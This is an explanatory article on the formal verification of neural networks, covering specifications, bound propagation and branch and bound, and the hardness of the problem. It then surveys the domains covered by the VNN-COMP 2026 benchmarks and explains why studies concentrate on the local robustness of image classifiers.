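# Benchmarks for the formal verification of neural networks outside image classification

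## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that every input in a specified set leads to an acceptable output, or finding an input that does not. The idea comes from software verification, where a proof covers every possible run of a program, not just the runs that were tested. It matters for neural networks because they learn their behaviour from a finite set of examples and then must handle inputs outside that set. An aircraft controller or a malware filter can do well on every held-out test example and still go wrong on an input very close to one of them.

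It is usually impossible to prove that a neural network is correct in every respect. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or translate English into Hindi, which is why people train networks for such tasks. People can, however, state particular things that a network must or must not do, and verification checks these statements. The value of a proof therefore depends on how well people choose the statement to be proved.

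### The network and the specification

A network, for this purpose, is a function $f$ that takes a vector of $m$ real numbers to a vector of $n$ real numbers. It consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and passes every component of the result through a fixed non-linear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. If $V_{i-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $i$, the vector that leaves it is

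$$V_i = \text{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i).$$

The last layer usually has no ReLU. A classifier outputs one score for each class, and its label for an input is normally the class with the highest score.

A specification has two parts: a precondition $P$ on the inputs and a postcondition $Q$ on the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the verification problem as the question whether

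$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition $P$ but whose output breaks the postcondition, and a single one refutes the property. Both conditions are usually linear. Typically, $P$ gives each input variable a lower and an upper limit, so the allowed inputs form a box.

For example, the oldest benchmark in the field, from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), uses 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network receives five measurements (the distance to an intruding aircraft, angles and speeds) and scores five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One specification requires the score of the advisory "clear of conflict" to stay below 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower than the aircraft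 itself. The Reluplex program proved this for 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other four.

A second specification from the same set required that, under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory. Reluplex found counterexamples on 35 networks. The behaviour was acceptable, however, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, which may have been a turn. The specification needed correcting, so a counterexample is not always evidence against the network.

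Researchers have studied one kind of specification more than any other. Local robustness requires that small changes to a given input $x_0$ leave its label alone:

$$\forall x':\; \|x' - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(f(x')) = \text{label}(f(x_0)).$$

The double bars with the subscript ∞ denote the maximum norm, the largest change in any single component. For an image, the precondition lets every pixel change independently by up to $\varepsilon$. Cordeiro and colleagues use a variant in which the output vector may move by at most a small distance $\delta$. The two properties are not equivalent, because a tiny shift in the scores can flip a label that was nearly tied, and a large shift can leave a clear winner in place.

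The size of $\varepsilon$ affects both whether the property holds and how long verification takes. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary input points on one ACAS Xu network. At one point, the label held for every change up to 0.025, but there was a counterexample within 0.05. At another, the label held for every $\varepsilon$ they tried, but the proof took 6 seconds for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and about four hours for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. All these specifications constrain a single run of one network, whereas relational properties, such as the requirement that a higher input never lower the output, compare several runs.

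### Instances and verdicts

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification or find a counterexample. Developers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020, and its terms are now in common use. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) define an instance as one network, one specification and one time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances. The 2026 ACAS Xu benchmark combines 45 networks and 10 specifications into 186 instances, with a total time limit of six hours, an average of just under two minutes per instance.

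The names of the verdicts come from logic and can seem reversed at first, because a verifier treats the instance as a search for a counterexample. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists and the property fails, while "unsat" means that none exists and the property holds. A verifier that can establish neither returns "unknown" or times out.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance it accepts. An unsound verifier is dangerous, whereas an incomplete one only leaves some instances unsettled. Complete verifiers also leave some instances unsettled in practice, because they run out of time.

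Testing and attack search can show that a property is false, but they cannot prove that it is true. Testing evaluates the network on chosen or random inputs. Attack search usually relies on projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed set. A property may still be false when these methods find no counterexample, so Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, say that neither can guarantee the absence of errors. For example, three ReLUs are enough to build an output that spikes on one millionth of an input interval and is zero everywhere else. A million random samples miss the spike more than a third of the time, and a gradient search that starts outside it cannot move toward it because the gradient there is zero.

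Two entrants in the 2026 competition show the difference. SobolBox samples the allowed inputs, improves the most promising samples by optimisation, and records the range of outputs it finds. If that range contains no violation, it returns unsat. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound"; the network can produce outputs that the program did not find. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier, also starts by searching for a violation, using projected gradient descent. If the search fails, it computes bounds that the outputs cannot exceed. It returns unsat only if those bounds rule out a violation, and unknown otherwise.

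### A worked example

Consider a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

The network computes $f(x) = |x|$, but a verifier is given only the weights. The precondition is $-1 \le x \le 1$ and the postcondition is $f(x) \le 1.5$. The property is true because the largest output on this interval is 1.

The simplest way to prove it is bound propagation, which pushes the whole input interval through the network. Albarghouthi sets out the rules. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the ends of an interval. Adding two intervals adds their lower ends together and their upper ends together. Because ReLU never decreases, one applies it to each end separately.

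| Inputs considered | Range of ReLU(x) | Range of ReLU(−x) | Computed range of f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The first row gives an upper limit of 2, which is above 1.5, so the answer is unknown. The limit is correct but loose. Intervals do not capture how two quantities depend on each other, so the limit allows both ReLUs to output 1 at once, which would require $x$ to be both 1 and −1.

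A verifier can fix this by splitting the instance at $x = 0$ and bounding each half separately. The second ReLU is always zero on the right half and the first is always zero on the left, and the limit drops to 1 in both cases. Since 1 is below 1.5 and the two halves cover every allowed input, the property holds and the verdict is unsat. Branch and bound repeats this procedure. It bounds a case, discards it if the limits prove the property there, and splits it further if they do not.

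If the postcondition is instead $f(x) \le 0.8$, the upper bound of 1 on each half no longer proves the property. Further splitting cannot prove it either, because some piece always contains $x = 1$. Evaluating the network there gives $f(1) = 1$, which exceeds 0.8, so $x = 1$ is a counterexample and the verdict is sat. A practical verifier therefore combines bounding with a search for counterexamples.

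Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. On the interval from −1 to 1, the straight line $(x+1)/2$ lies on or above $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and $(1-x)/2$ lies on or above $\text{ReLU}(-x)$. The two lines sum to 1 for every $x$, so $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most 1, and the original property follows. Interval bounds lose the fact that both terms depend on the same $x$, while bounds written as lines in $x$ keep it. In a deep network these linear bounds also leave gaps, and the verifier still has to split.

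### Why the problem is hard, and what the leading tools do

One split settled two ReLUs, but in general each ReLU has two states, active when it passes its input through and inactive when it outputs zero, so a network with $n$ of them has up to $2^n$ combinations of states. Within one combination the network is linear, and a linear program decides the question quickly. The obstacle is the number of combinations, which is up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. Reluplex visited a tiny fraction of them. Its 41 proofs of the distant-intruder property took about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours in total.

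No known method avoids the exponential growth in the worst case. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a proposed solution of the right kind is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. Katz and colleagues argued this by turning 3-SAT, the hard problem of satisfying many either-or conditions at once, into a network. The expression $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$ represents one such condition, because it equals 1 if at least one of three 0-or-1 inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

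Sälzer and Lange found gaps in that proof and repaired them. The original argument for membership in NP was to guess a counterexample and run the network on it, but it did not show that the counterexample could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of every ReLU and solve a linear program for the rest, which also bounds the number of digits. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows the same for deep networks only four units wide. Simplifying the architecture therefore does not generally avoid the hardness, though a worst-case result is little evidence of how hard a typical instance is.

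The strongest verifiers of 2026 manage the growth with the two techniques of the worked example. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, took first place. It propagates linear bounds, tunes them by gradient ascent, and feeds the constraints from each split back into the bounds. Vibecheck and PyRAT, which came second and third, also combine bounds with branch and bound. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, adds clause learning from logic solvers, recording why a case failed so that it can avoid similar ones. All four ran on machines with a graphics processor, which suits bound propagation because the work is largely matrix operations and the processor can bound many cases in parallel.

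Verifiers also differ in what they split. PyRAT splits the input ranges of small networks and the states of individual ReLUs in large ones. Halving every input range once produces 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but $2^{3072}$ for a small colour image, which has 3,072 inputs, so splitting on ReLUs is the only realistic choice for the image.

### What an instance looks like on disk

In the competition, the verifier receives each instance as two files and a time limit. The first file contains the network in ONNX, an exchange format that the main machine-learning frameworks can write. The second contains the specification in VNN-LIB, a small language of logical assertions about the network's inputs and outputs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the specification is kept separate from the network so that a verifier can work on the same network file that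 the finished product will run. Their new version of the language also supports several networks at once.

The specification file describes the counterexample, not the property. Whoever writes it must negate the postcondition first, by hand. For the worked example, where the property is $f(x) \le 1.5$, the assertions in the older version of the language read:

```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
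(assert (> Y0 1.5))
```

The first two lines are the precondition and the third is the postcondition turned round. For local robustness the negated part is a list of alternatives, because a counterexample may receive any of the wrong labels. With three classes and the correct label 0, it is enough that either other score reaches the first:

```
(assert (or (>= Y1 Y0) (>= Y2 Y0)))
```

Such files get long because the older version needs separate limits for every input. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a file that takes a couple of thousand lines to encode a property of a network with 792 inputs and 10 classes, though the property can be written in one line of mathematics.

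A file without the negation is still valid but means something else. With `(<= Y0 1.5)` in the last line of the first example, the input $x = 0$ satisfies every assertion, so the verifier returns sat although the property is true. Forgetting the negation can also make a false property appear proved, which is worse. If somebody wants to prove that $f(x) \ge 2$ on the same interval, which is false for every input, and writes the condition without negating it, no input satisfies it. The verifier then returns unsat, which is usually read as a proof of the property.

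## Which verification benchmarks exist, and which domains do they cover?

The VNN-COMP benchmark set is the main shared collection of such files. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 30 benchmarks with 553 networks and 3,618 instances. The competition scores 24 of the benchmarks (3,373 instances) in a regular track and the other six (245 instances) in an extended track.

About a third of the instances concern images, and one text benchmark supplies another 30%. The rest cover control, computer systems, malware, power grids, aircraft maintenance and artificial problems that test the verifiers. In the table, "k" stands for thousands and "M" for millions of parameters (the learned weights and biases). An (E) marks the extended track, and a dash means Ladner and colleagues give no usable figure.

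| Domain | Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What the specifications require | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | CIFAR100 | 2.5M–3.8M | 3,072 | Same label under small pixel changes | 200 |
| Image classification | TinyImageNet | 3.6M | 9,408 | Same label under small pixel changes | 200 |
| Image classification | ViT | 68k–76k | 3,072 | Same label under small pixel changes | 200 |
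| Image classification | CORA | 575k–1.1M | 784–3,072 | Same label under small pixel changes | 180 |
| Image classification | Challenging Certified Training | – | – | Same label under small pixel changes | 60 |
| Image classification | Traffic signs | 0.9M–1.8M | 2.7k–12k | Same label under small pixel changes | 45 |
| Image classification | VGGNet16 | 138M | 150,528 | Same label when one, several or all pixels change | 18 |
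| Image classification | MetaRoom | 466k–7.4M | 5,376 | Same label when the camera moves slightly | 100 |
| Image classification | Distribution shift | 342k–855k | 792 | Same label when a handwritten digit is slanted | 72 |
| Object detection | YOLO | – | 8,112 | A detected object stays detected | 72 |
| Object detection | CCTSDB (E) | 100k | 2 | No description | 39 |
| Object detection | Collins Aerospace (E) | 1.8M | 1.2M | No description | 6 |
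| Image generation | cGAN | 500k–68M | 5 | The image shows a vehicle at the requested distance | 21 |
| Control | ACAS Xu | 13k | 5 | Conditions on collision advisories | 186 |
| Control | LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | A controlled quadrotor is stable | 80 |
| Control | LinearizeNN | 203k | 4 | Output stays close to a linear model | 60 |
| Control | cersyve | 1k–4k | 2–6 | A safety certificate is valid in every state | 12 |
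| Control | Adaptive cruise control (E) | – | – | No description | 50 |
| Control | Isomorphic ACAS Xu (E) | – | – | A comparison of networks, judging by the name | 50 |
| Control | Monotonic ACAS Xu (E) | – | – | Monotonicity, judging by the name | 50 |
| Text | safeNLP | 4k | 30 | One class for a sentence and its rewordings | 1,080 |
| Computer systems | NN4Sys | 33k–37M | 1–308 | Bounded error, monotonicity | 194 |
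| Malware | MalBeWare | 102k–1.5M | 4k | Same class under small input changes | 150 |
| Power grids | ml4acopf | 4k–680k | 22–402 | Physical limits hold within a tolerance | 69 |
| Maintenance | Collins RUL | 60k–262k | 400–800 | Robustness, monotonicity, output ranges | 62 |
| Unclear | smart_turn_multimodal (E) | – | – | No description | 50 |
| Verifier tests | Relusplitter | 13k–625k | 5–3k | Older specifications on harder networks | 120 |
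| Verifier tests | SAT ReLU | 100–35k | 2–100 | Logic problems with known answers | 100 |
| Verifier tests | SoundnessBench | 1.7M | 12k | Synthetic, some with hidden counterexamples | 60 |
| Verifier tests | TLL Verify Bench | 17k–67M | 2 | Output above or below a random number | 32 |

Control networks have between two and six inputs, whereas most image networks have thousands. The number of inputs matters more for verification than the domain does, because splitting the input ranges is practical only when there are few inputs. Some vision benchmarks also have few inputs because they place an image generator in front of the network. In cGAN, for example, the inputs are a requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A generator turns these into a camera image of a vehicle ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The specification requires the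 estimate to be close to the requested distance. LinearizeNN uses the same approach for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera.

The number of networks is a poor measure of variety, since 238 of the 553 belong to the four benchmarks that test verifiers. SAT ReLU has 100, one for each randomly generated logic formula. Relusplitter has 104, many of which are older networks rewritten to be harder to verify while still computing the same function.

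The object-detection benchmarks use networks that must locate objects as well as label them. The YOLO benchmark uses a simplified version of the YOLO detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. Its specification holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one predicted box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. CCTSDB, named after a Chinese traffic-sign dataset, has only two effective inputs. The Collins Aerospace detection benchmark has 1.2 million inputs, and its six instances share a six-hour time budget. The remaining benchmark outside control, smart_turn_multimodal, has one network and 50 instances. Its name suggests that the network combines several kinds of input.

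### How much of the set is local robustness?

On a strict count, a quarter of the instances check whether an image classifier keeps its label under small pixel changes. The sum runs over Challenging Certified Training, CIFAR100, CORA, TinyImageNet, traffic signs, VGGNet16 and ViT, in that order:

$$60 + 200 + 180 + 200 + 45 + 18 + 200 = 903, \qquad 903 / 3618 = 25.0\%.$$

The count assigns whole benchmarks, going by the specifications that their proposers describe. It does not go through the files one by one.

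A wider count adds safeNLP and MalBeWare. Their inputs are not photographs of objects, but their specifications have the same form, one fixed class everywhere in a small region. In safeNLP the region is the smallest box that contains the numerical encodings of a sentence and its generated rewordings. With these two the total is

$$903 + 1080 + 150 = 2133, \qquad 2133 / 3618 = 59.0\%.$$

MalBeWare is the less certain addition, because Ladner and colleagues do not describe its specifications. Without it the share would be 55%.

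Both figures leave out four borderline benchmarks. MetaRoom and the distribution-shift benchmark both require the label to stay the same, but MetaRoom changes the image by moving the camera and the distribution-shift benchmark by slanting a digit. YOLO covers object detection. Relusplitter reuses instances from ACAS Xu and three older image classification benchmarks. Including all four borderline benchmarks raises the strict count to 1,267 instances (35%) and the wider count to 2,497 (69%). These are upper limits because some of the Relusplitter instances come from ACAS Xu.

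The result also depends heavily on what one counts. The safeNLP benchmark alone accounts for half of the wider total, and its instances have a time limit of only 20 seconds each.

| Group | Share of instances | Share of benchmarks | Share of total time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers under pixel changes | 903 of 3,618 (25%) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 36.3 of 147.5 hours (25%) |
| The same plus safeNLP and MalBeWare | 2,133 of 3,618 (59%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 46.5 of 147.5 hours (32%) |

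Most instances therefore require one fixed class in a small region, but this is not true of most benchmarks. The share of benchmarks is more relevant to tool developers, because the competition weights every benchmark equally in a track's score, however many instances it has. All nine benchmarks are in the regular track, where they make up 37.5% of the 24 benchmarks.

### How the set has changed

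The competition began with a much narrower set. The VNN-COMP repository for 2020 describes most of that year's benchmarks as image classifiers, primarily for MNIST (handwritten digits) with some for CIFAR (small colour photographs); ACAS Xu was the exception.

By 2022 there were 12 benchmarks. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) classifies six of them as tests of the local robustness of image classifiers. One of the six used bias fields, a kind of distortion that its proposers had converted into ordinary limits on each pixel.

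*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. Six of these 25 meet the strict definition used above, compared with seven of 30 in 2026. König's definition is slightly wider, and a fair comparison with 2022 should include MetaRoom because it too converts its camera movements into limits on each pixel. The counts are then six of 12 in 2022, seven of 25 in 2025 and eight of 30 in 2026.

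The share has thus fallen from a half to a little over a quarter, although the number of such benchmarks has grown slightly. All 25 benchmarks from 2025 returned in 2026, along with five new ones. Only one of the five, Challenging Certified Training, is for image classification. The other four are adaptive cruise control, the two ACAS Xu variants and smart_turn_multimodal, and their proposers supplied all four only in VNN-LIB 2.0.

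### Who proposes benchmarks, and who chooses between them

Anyone may propose a benchmark if they can share its networks and properties publicly. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set 8 May as the deadline for new benchmarks and 29 May for the vote. According to the VNN-COMP website, a proposer supplies the networks, the specifications, a way to generate instances from a random seed, and time limits totalling no more than six hours.

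Many people who propose benchmarks also build verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of the 30 benchmarks, and 13 of those come from people who entered a tool in 2026. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven, including NN4Sys with researchers at Northeastern University. Stanley Bak, whose group at Stony Brook University entered both nnenum and Vibecheck, helped propose three. The teams behind CORA, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple proposed one each.

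Tool developers propose a large part of the benchmarks on which their own tools compete, and this overlap is greatest for image classification. They proposed six of the seven image-classification benchmarks in the strict count, with 858 of the 903 instances. The seventh, on traffic signs, came from the West University of Timișoara. Several of the more applied benchmarks came from groups other than tool developers, including the maintenance benchmark from Collins Aerospace and the power-grid benchmark from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory. This pattern does not show that tool developers choose images because images suit their tools.

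VNN-COMP has had a regular track and an extended track since 2024. Tool participants vote on which track a benchmark enters, and each team had one vote in 2025, according to that year's competition site. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if it receives at least one vote but fewer than half. A benchmark with no votes would go unscored, but this didn't happen in 2025 or 2026.

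A benchmark's place in the regular track is therefore evidence of tool developers' interest, not of the application's importance. All four benchmarks that exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0 were placed in the extended track, probably because teams prefer benchmarks that their programs can already read, though Ladner and colleagues do not report the reasons for the votes. Assignments can change quickly. Seven benchmarks, including the power-grid benchmark and LSNC-ReLU, moved from the extended to the regular track between 2025 and 2026.

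### Errors and omissions in the 2026 figures

Ladner and colleagues list those seven benchmarks in the regular track in one overview table, which gives instance counts, but in the extended track in another, which gives network sizes. The second table is probably left over from 2025, because it omits all five new benchmarks and has the same tracks as the table that Kaulen and colleagues published a year earlier.

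The scores confirm that the table of counts is right. A tool can earn at most 100 points per benchmark, and α,β-CROWN earned 2,344 in the regular track. That would be impossible with the 16 regular benchmarks in the older table.

MalBeWare and the entire extended track, seven benchmarks in all, have no description. Five benchmarks have no published network size. These are Challenging Certified Training and the four that exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues say they will add the missing descriptions when they obtain them. Until then, readers have to use the specification files to work out what the adaptive cruise control specifications require.

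There are also smaller discrepancies:

- The table of counts gives safeNLP one network, but its proposers describe two.
- It gives cersyve 12 networks, but its proposers describe nine control tasks with two networks each, which would make 18.
- LinearizeNN has a time budget of 15 hours and ml4acopf one of 11.5 hours, despite the six-hour limit.
- The table of sizes gives YOLO between 1 and 308 inputs, the same range as NN4Sys. The described image, with three colour channels of 52 by 52 pixels, has 8,112.
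- The same table gives TinyImageNet 9,408 inputs, which fits images of 56 by 56 pixels, but its proposers describe images of 64 by 64.

None of these has much effect on the shares above. The instance counts add up to the published totals, and even six missing cersyve instances would change the overall number by less than 0.2%.

### Collections outside VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP mostly checks networks in open loop. A separate annual event, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural networks that control physical systems, where the specification concerns the behaviour of the whole system over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this category as complementary to VNN-COMP. The 2026 edition had 12 benchmarks, the same as in 2025, and four participating tools, which the organisers do not rank. In one benchmark, a car must keep a safe distance for five seconds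 after the car in front starts to brake. The networks are small by the standards of image classification. For example, the controller in the car benchmark has five layers of 20 neurons each.

For computer systems there is a larger collection than the one in the competition. NN4SysBench covers six tasks in which a neural network replaces a conventional algorithm:

- finding where a database stores a record
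- testing whether an item belongs to a set
- estimating how many rows a database query will return
- controlling how fast a computer sends data over the internet
- choosing the resolution of streamed video
- scheduling jobs on a cluster of machines

The NN4Sys benchmark in VNN-COMP contains only the database lookup, row estimation and video tasks. The paper *NN4SysBench* explains that current verifiers offer limited support for networks of this kind, so the collection also includes a verifier-compatible version of roughly the same difficulty. This version simplifies some of the original designs. For example, a database index may use a tree of small networks, in which the first network selects the next, and the competition version replaces the tree with one larger network.

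NeuroCodeBench contains neural networks written as C programs, so both general software verifiers and specialised tools can check them. The same project produced SAT ReLU, the benchmark of logic problems in VNN-COMP.

### Domains without a benchmark

VNN-COMP and the control and computer-systems collections have no finance benchmarks, such as networks for credit scoring, fraud detection, insurance pricing or trading. They also have none for recommendation systems, although Ladner and colleagues name these first among the areas where people now use deep learning.

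The benchmarks barely cover medicine. One of the two safeNLP datasets consists of questions to medical chatbots, but there is no benchmark for diagnosis, medical imaging or dosing. Coverage of text is also narrow despite its 1,080 instances, because the verifier checks only a small classifier of about 4,000 parameters. The classifier's input is a list of numbers that a language model computes from each sentence, and the language model itself is not verified.

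Malware, power grids and maintenance each have a single benchmark in VNN-COMP. A good result on one of these covers only one group's networks, data and choice of specification, and it cannot be checked on a second benchmark from the same field.

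## Why do most verification studies check image classifiers for local robustness?

Published research concentrates more on local robustness than the competition benchmarks do. Boetius and Leue wrote in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) that verification approaches "almost exclusively" consider small regions around known inputs. According to König, studies of local robustness most often use classifiers trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 as benchmarks.

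### How the property spread

Cordeiro and colleagues trace the field to neural networks that act as controllers, not to image classifiers. One example is the set of aircraft advisory networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex in 2017. The engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote the specifications for these networks. Under one specification, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

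Local robustness came from machine learning research. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changing an image too slightly for a person to see could make even a very accurate classifier mislabel it. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example. The finding attracted a lot of attention, partly because the same weakness in a car's vision system could make the car miss a pedestrian.

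One response to adversarial examples was adversarial training, which adds worst-case altered images to the training data. This makes adversarial examples rarer but cannot show that none remain. Proving that there are none near a given image requires a verifier, so verification researchers took up this property, known as local robustness. Katz and colleagues had already checked it at a few points, as a side experiment in a paper about aircraft. By the first VNN-COMP, a verification competition held in 2020, image classifiers dominated the benchmarks.

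### What made it convenient

The main attraction of local robustness is probably that the test label supplies the postcondition. A script can generate specifications for hundreds of correctly classified images from their labels and a chosen $\varepsilon$, without anyone needing to understand the application. The traffic-sign benchmark, for example, has 45 instances, from three networks, three random images for each network and five values of $\varepsilon$. Counterexamples are also easy to check. Boetius and Leue point out that the fixed reference image determines the right class, so a single run of the network shows whether a suspected counterexample is real.

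Researchers have also checked local robustness on other labelled data, such as the sentences in safeNLP, which suggests that the labels matter more than the images.

Local robustness also has no obvious alternative for images. Ideally, a specification would cover every input the network will receive in use, a set called the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so researchers approximate it with small regions around the images they have.

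Public datasets and networks make this kind of study easy to repeat. König compared eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, all taken from earlier verification work. At least 24 of the 41 MNIST networks came from the repository of a single verifier, ERAN. Anyone who develops a new method can reuse these networks and compare results with older papers, which gives the next developer a reason to do the same.

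The value of $\varepsilon$ also gives benchmark designers a simple way to set the difficulty. König's main comparison used $\varepsilon = 0.012$, about three of the 255 brightness steps of a pixel. The results for ReLU networks with the three verifiers that run on graphics processors were:

| Dataset | Instances | Settled by at least one verifier | Property holds | Property fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
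| MNIST | 2,500 | 2,308 | 2,180 | 128 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 2,364 | 102 | 2,262 |

The same $\varepsilon$ thus produced mostly proofs on one dataset and mostly counterexamples on the other. Designers can adjust $\varepsilon$ until the instances are neither too easy nor too hard, and then filter them. For the ViT benchmark, Ladner and colleagues report that the proposers set $\varepsilon$ to 1/255, then removed images for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample or which a simple bounding method could already verify.

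Researchers who work on certified training, which trains networks so that their robustness is easier to prove, also use local robustness verification. They report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the label holds within $\varepsilon$. A better verifier can raise this number without any change to the network. Two CIFAR-10 networks behind the Challenging Certified Training benchmark show how much the choice of verifier can affect certified accuracy. Both were tested at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ on 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

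| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The verifier's timeouts make it unclear which network is more robust. The wide network appears less robust, but if all its cases that timed out were provable, its certified accuracy would be 74.61%, higher than the other network could reach.

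The specification format also favoured local robustness. The first version of VNN-LIB could easily express a box of inputs and a list of wrong labels, but it could not directly relate two runs of a network or an output to an input. People who proposed other properties had to change the network instead. The LinearizeNN team, for instance, added a connection that copies the inputs to the output so that the specification could compare inputs with outputs. The format probably helped to sustain the trend, but it cannot have started it, because VNN-COMP adopted the format only in its second year, when images already dominated. Version 2.0 removed many of these limits, and the four benchmarks written only for that version are all outside image classification.

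Finally, tool builders proposed most of the image benchmarks, and their reasons, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, mainly concern verifiers. The ViT benchmark is meant to encourage methods for transformers, VGGNet16 to increase network size, and CORA to reward speed. A developer with such an aim needs a network of the right kind and a property that nobody will dispute, and a labelled image provides the property without extra work. König adds that researchers who propose verification methods have often created benchmarks solely to evaluate their own method.

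### What a robustness proof leaves out

A proof of local robustness covers very little of the input space. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 inputs and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the allowed range for each input is at most 16/255 of its full range. The region's share of the total volume is therefore at most

$$\left(\frac{16}{255}\right)^{3072} \approx 10^{-3694},$$

and 10,000 test images raise this only to about $10^{-3690}$. Volume exaggerates the problem, because almost all of the input space is noise that no camera would record. Even so, a second photograph of the same object will usually differ from the first by more than 8/255 in at least one pixel, and then the proof does not apply to it. Boetius and Leue make this their main objection, since a network in use is very likely to meet inputs that are not close to any known one.

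An early experiment gives indirect evidence that this matters. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) tested eight classifiers of handwritten digits, all with more than 99% accuracy on the usual test set. They used a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into images, to produce new digits. When they trained this model on rotated, sheared and shifted digits as well as the originals, the classifiers' accuracy on the digits it produced fell to between 92.8% and 97.7%.

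Some of these errors may come from the generated images rather than the classifiers. When Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, four of the images were unrecognisable or misidentified. Two of the eight classifiers had been trained to be robust, and Fijalkow and Gupta conclude that such training helps with natural changes to an image. Their figures support this for only one of the two. The other scored 93.2%, within the range of the three ordinary networks trained on the same data (92.8% to 93.8%).

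Small independent pixel changes also resemble few of the disturbances that affect camera images. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes deliberate attacks from corruption such as blur, rain, snow and changes in brightness. Researchers mostly use formal verification for attacks and testing for corruption. The usual region leaves out some realistic corruption and includes a lot of unrealistic noise. Brightening an image by 10% of the full range would hardly bother a person, but it changes many pixels by about 25/255, well outside a region of 8/255. That region also contains vast numbers of noise patterns that no weather or lens would produce. The traffic-sign benchmark has this mismatch, since its proposers mention partly hidden signs as a reason for the work but specify only small changes to all the pixels.

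A third difficulty is that the required label may be wrong. If an image lies near the border between two classes, a correct classifier should change its answer somewhere in the region, but the specification would count this as a failure. This is probably rare for clear photographs and a small $\varepsilon$, but there seems to be little direct evidence on how often it happens.

Boetius and Leue note that a simple form of global robustness, which requires robustness at every input, forces a network to give the same answer for every input. Any image can be turned into any other by changing every pixel gradually, and with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ this takes at most 32 steps. If no step may change the label, all images must have the same label. A useful classifier therefore has to violate robustness somewhere, and test images are a rough guide to where it should not.

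The way a network reaches a label can also change even when the label doesn't. Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, calls the stability of predictions "not enough" and adds the stability of explanations, which requires a saliency map to stay close to the expected one. A saliency map shows how strongly each input influences the output.

### Global specifications and the language problem

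Boetius and Leue propose specifications that cover the whole input domain. Their examples include monotonicity, limits on how fast the output may change, and a fairness condition under which changing only a sensitive attribute, such as gender, must not change the decision. If a network satisfies such a property, the guarantee also holds for inputs unlike anything in the training data. They cite successful proofs of global robustness and individual fairness as evidence that verifying such specifications is feasible. The drawback is that a verifier usually has to analyze two or more copies of the network at once.

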